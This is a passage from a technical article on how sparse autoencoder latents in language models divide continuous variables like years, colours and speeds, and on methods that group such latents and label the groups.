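The immediate neighbours have a positive coupling because their ranges overlap by half. With a standard deviation of 2 years instead of 6, each latent would be active for only nine years. Immediate neighbours would then never be active together, and their coupling would be as negative as the penalty allows.

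Bhalla and colleagues use the average sign of a group's couplings to distinguish the three regimes. The average is close to +1 under compact capture, close to −1 under shattering, and in between under dilution. The three invented latents have two positive couplings and one negative, for an average sign of 0.33. In theory, the clustering step finds clear groups in the first two regimes but not under dilution. The Llama autoencoders are in the dilution regime, so the pipeline needs the check on dimensions.

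Exclusion between rare latents is also hard to detect. If two latents are each active on 200 of 10 million tokens, we would expect them to coincide on only 0.004 tokens by chance, so never seeing them together doesn't show that they exclude each other. But if the same corpus has 800 mentions of a year, and those tokens can be identified using other latents, we would expect 50 coincidences by chance, so having none would be obvious. Restricting the data to passages that name a year would have the same effect.

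A more serious difficulty for year latents is that the group can also include latents for topics. Bhalla and colleagues rely on the Ising model to separate latents that share a variable from latents whose concepts merely occur together in text. The model removes associations that run through a third latent, but 1943 and the war are directly associated in almost any corpus. A latent for the words "World War II" could therefore keep a positive coupling with the 1943 latent and end up in its group. A sweep with neutral sentences would show which latents in the group actually vary with the year.

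### What the pipeline found

On the artificial data with 48 known shapes, the couplings formed blocks that matched the shapes, and the groups recovered each type of shape without supervision. The blocks were cleanest when the autoencoder could activate roughly 8 to 16 latents per point. With a lower limit, shapes shared latents and the blocks were weak, while a higher limit split the latents for a single shape into several blocks.

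For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways to measure whether two latents belong together:

- the similarity of their decoder directions
- the probability that one is active given that the other is
- the correlation between their activation strengths
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often they coincide with what chance would predict
- the Ising coupling

They took the three most relevant latents for each of three variables (colours, days and temperature) and checked whether each measure separated the variables. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated them most clearly, while decoder similarity and correlation failed to separate them.

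Besides the problem described earlier with neighbours on a curve, decoder similarity can fail under compact capture, because the latents that span a shape may be nearly perpendicular to one another.

The comparison covered only nine latents, which form 36 pairs, and in nine of those pairs both latents belonged to the same variable. It didn't include years. It also gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional probability, which is much simpler. Conditional probability can link only latents that are active together, so its success suggests that the selected latents overlapped and that the test hardly involved latents that exclude each other.

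When run on the whole autoencoder, the pipeline found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, all of which the researchers had already studied with labelled data. It also found a group they hadn't looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. This is the best argument for the method, because a sweep can only test variables that somebody thought to include.

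Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless consider grouping after training unreliable and call it "a workaround, not a solution". Their main concern is mixed selectivity, where one latent responds to parts of several variables. A latent active both on years near 1943 and on temperatures near freezing would link two unrelated groups. Louvain would have to assign it to one group, leaving a gap in the other.

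Other measures might handle exclusion better. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) represents each latent by the model's internal states on the tokens that activate it most, weighted by activation. The distance between two latents is the least total movement needed to turn one set of states into the other. If the states differed only in the year, the 1943 latent would be 12 years from each neighbour, and the outer two would be 24 years apart. These distances would give the order of the latents even if their ranges never overlapped. But in real states the distance also depends on topic, and Cao and colleagues tested the method on circuits, not on tiled variables.

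### Months, colours and driving speeds

Two studies from October 2026 give further evidence that a group of latents can together show a shape that no single latent shows. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) studied an autoencoder with 131,072 latents for a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. They recorded the activations of twelve month latents on all 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31". A principal component analysis of these activations showed curved structure like that in the full 3,072-dimensional embeddings. The activations of eight colour latents on 374 hexadecimal codes for strong colours gave the same result.

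The analysis used only the latents' activations, not their directions, so the structure must come from which latents are active together and how strongly. The month latents therefore can't be simple on-off detectors. If each were equally active on every date in its own month and inactive otherwise, the months would be equally far apart and would not form a curve.

This result supports grouping by activity, but it doesn't test whether an algorithm can find the groups, because Peng and colleagues chose both sets by inspection. They also interpret the result differently from Bhalla and colleagues, treating single latents in a large enough dictionary as the basic units and a curve as a pattern in how those units occur together.

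The other study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026), concerns a model that plans a car's path from a front camera, the car's recent motion and an instruction to turn or go straight. It also reduced activations to on and off, but linked two latents only if their correlation exceeded +0.35. This produced four groups of 64, 36, 34 and 27 latents. One group corresponded to left turns and one to right turns. The other two corresponded to driving straight, one in scenes about one standard deviation slower than average and the other in scenes about one standard deviation faster.

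Gagvani and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents encode speed, which seems right. But the method divided speed into two groups and did not show that they belong to one scale. Slow and fast latents are rarely active in the same scene, so positive correlations can't join them. The choice of threshold doesn't seem to have caused the split, since a clustering method without a threshold put 94.3% of the latents in the same groups. If the method had also linked latents that exclude each other, it might have joined the two speed groups, but it might also have merged left turns with right turns.

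### What a group label would contain

For the invented latent and its two neighbours, a group label could begin "the year stated in a passage, covered from 1919 to 1967 by three latents in chronological order". The details of each latent would follow:

| Position | Peak | Half strength | Active range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 1931 | 1924 and 1938 | 1919 to 1943 |
| Middle | 1943 | 1936 and 1950 | 1931 to 1955 |
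| Latest | 1955 | 1948 and 1962 | 1943 to 1967 |

With this label, a reader could work out a year from the three activations and would know that switching off the middle latent leaves most of the activity for 1950 in place.

An explainer working on one latent at a time might label these three "the Great Depression", "World War II" and "the 1950s", and someone browsing the labels probably wouldn't connect them. If the explainer saw examples from all three together, the topics would vary from bread lines to tank battles to suburbs, while the dates would form a continuous run. Grouping could therefore help an explainer notice the variable before anyone plots a tuning curve. The explainer might still write "twentieth-century history", so the group would also need a sweep.

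Real year latents would need a more complicated label that describes both position in the decade and position in the century, because some of them follow the last digit of the year.

Some newer autoencoders avoid the list of peaks by treating the group as a single unit from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers, which divide the code into small blocks and limit the number of active blocks rather than active latents. Each active block adds a vector to the reconstruction. The overall size of the block's activation measures how strongly a concept is present, and the activation's position in the block's space shows which version of the concept it is. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) points out that this allows a whole colour circle to activate as one unit.

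Using a block to represent a year would separate the year from the strength of the response, which a single activation mixes together. The block could represent 1936 and 1950 at full strength but in different positions. Its label would need only the variable and a map from position to year.

So far this work has mainly concerned images. The architecture allows such blocks but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn them, so *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) adds guidance from objects in the image during training.

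### Who names the variable

None of these grouping methods produces a label like the one above. Bhalla and colleagues' pipeline outputs a group of latents and a shape, and people then have to decide what the shape represents, such as temperature or scientific uncertainty. They can make the same error here as with a label for a single latent. Someone who reads only the strongest examples at one end of the uncertainty scale might name the group after a topic such as laboratory equipment.

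Gagvani and colleagues label groups automatically. They take the 50 scenes that activate a group most, find the most common route instruction, and add whether the average speed was above or below the mean, which gives labels such as "straight, slow". This works because the researchers had already recorded route and speed for every scene, so the labels can't cover variables they didn't record. The labels also show only whether the speed was above or below the mean, so a group centred slightly below it would get the same speed label as a group for stationary cars.

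Automated labelling still works mainly one latent at a time. *SAEVerbalizer*, published in August 2026, filters its data by prompting a model to judge whether a latent has a single clear meaning, using the span with the highest activation as "the primary evidence". The filter doesn't compare the latent with its neighbours.

No published pipeline appears to write group labels that give peaks, widths and an order, or to score such labels. A simple test would be to give a scorer the group label and a year, and ask which latent is most active. For the invented group, the position labels identify the right latent for all 47 years, with no ties. The three topic labels identify it for only 25 years if the scorer reads them as the date ranges 1929 to 1938, 1939 to 1945 and 1950 to 1959. They are wrong about 1938, when the middle latent is already the most active, and no label fits the other 21 years.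 Unlike detection, this test would depend on where the peaks are.

### Pairs that divide one concept

Latents can also divide a concept that has no scale, as in the pairs that Kim and colleagues class as incoherent splitting. In one pair from Gemma 2 9B, the first latent was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second only on "state". The automated explanations described each latent accurately. The problem appeared only when an expert read the two sets of examples side by side and saw that the first latent was active on words beginning with "sta" but not on "state".

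A label for the pair could describe this directly as "words beginning with 'sta', with a separate latent for 'state'". Unlike this pair, the year latents have a meaningful order. The exact boundary between the 1943 and 1955 latents may be arbitrary, but 1955 comes later, and a year between the two peaks activates both.

Such pairs seemed rare. In their final results, the three experts assigned 57, 18 and 42 of the 16,384 latents (0.1% to 0.35%) to this category. These are probably undercounts, because on the reference set the experts found only 23% to 44% of the latents that belonged in the category.

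The search also began with decoder similarity. By default, the system cleared any latent whose similarity to others was below 0.40. That could exclude many neighbours on a scale, and may exclude more as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues compared latents with closely related meanings, such as those for words beginning with "a", "ab" and "ap". The median similarity between their directions was 0.144 in an autoencoder with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072. A low rate of incoherent splitting is therefore weak evidence that tiling is rare.

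### When a single label is enough

Labels for single latents are still useful. Goodfire grants that each may be accurate for its own stretch of the curve. That is often enough for search. Someone using the invented latent to find war passages would miss undated accounts of battles, but most of the top results would be about the war.

Labels for single latents are also easier to reuse if the latents are stable. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Bhalla and colleagues found weaker agreement, but they compared different types of autoencoder on a different kind of model. If a latent does persist, a careful label for it stays useful whether or not the latent belongs to a group.

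The label has limits when someone uses it to change the model. Bhalla and colleagues argue that pushing one latent often moves the activation off the curve. To change 1950 into 1943 with the invented group, the middle latent has to rise from 0.51 to 1.00 while the latest falls from 0.71 to 0.14 and the earliest rises from 0 to 0.14. Raising only the middle latent produces a combination that no year would cause, so the model's response is hard to predict.

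Circuit analysis, which traces how latents in different layers contribute to an output, has a similar problem. A circuit can contain hundreds of latents, and Cao and colleagues note that researchers often combine similar ones into "supernodes" by hand to make the circuit readable. Suppose a model's answer depends on the date of a 1950 farm report, and the invented latents contribute in proportion to their activations. The middle latent would supply 42% of the date signal and the latest 58%. With single labels, a reader would see "World War II" and "the 1950s" as separate influences, one of them puzzling, although both latents transmit the same date.

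Counting concepts from single labels can also give the wrong total. Zhang and Wang propose that an ideal dictionary should have exactly one latent for each concept, and they measure redundancy by looking for latents with nearly identical decoder directions. Eight latents spread around a circle would not count as redundant, because their directions differ. They could stand for eight concepts or one, depending on the level of detail, which Zhang and Wang say researchers must fix beforehand. If researchers count topic labels instead, they get one concept for each period that happens to have a familiar name, so the level of detail is set by accident.
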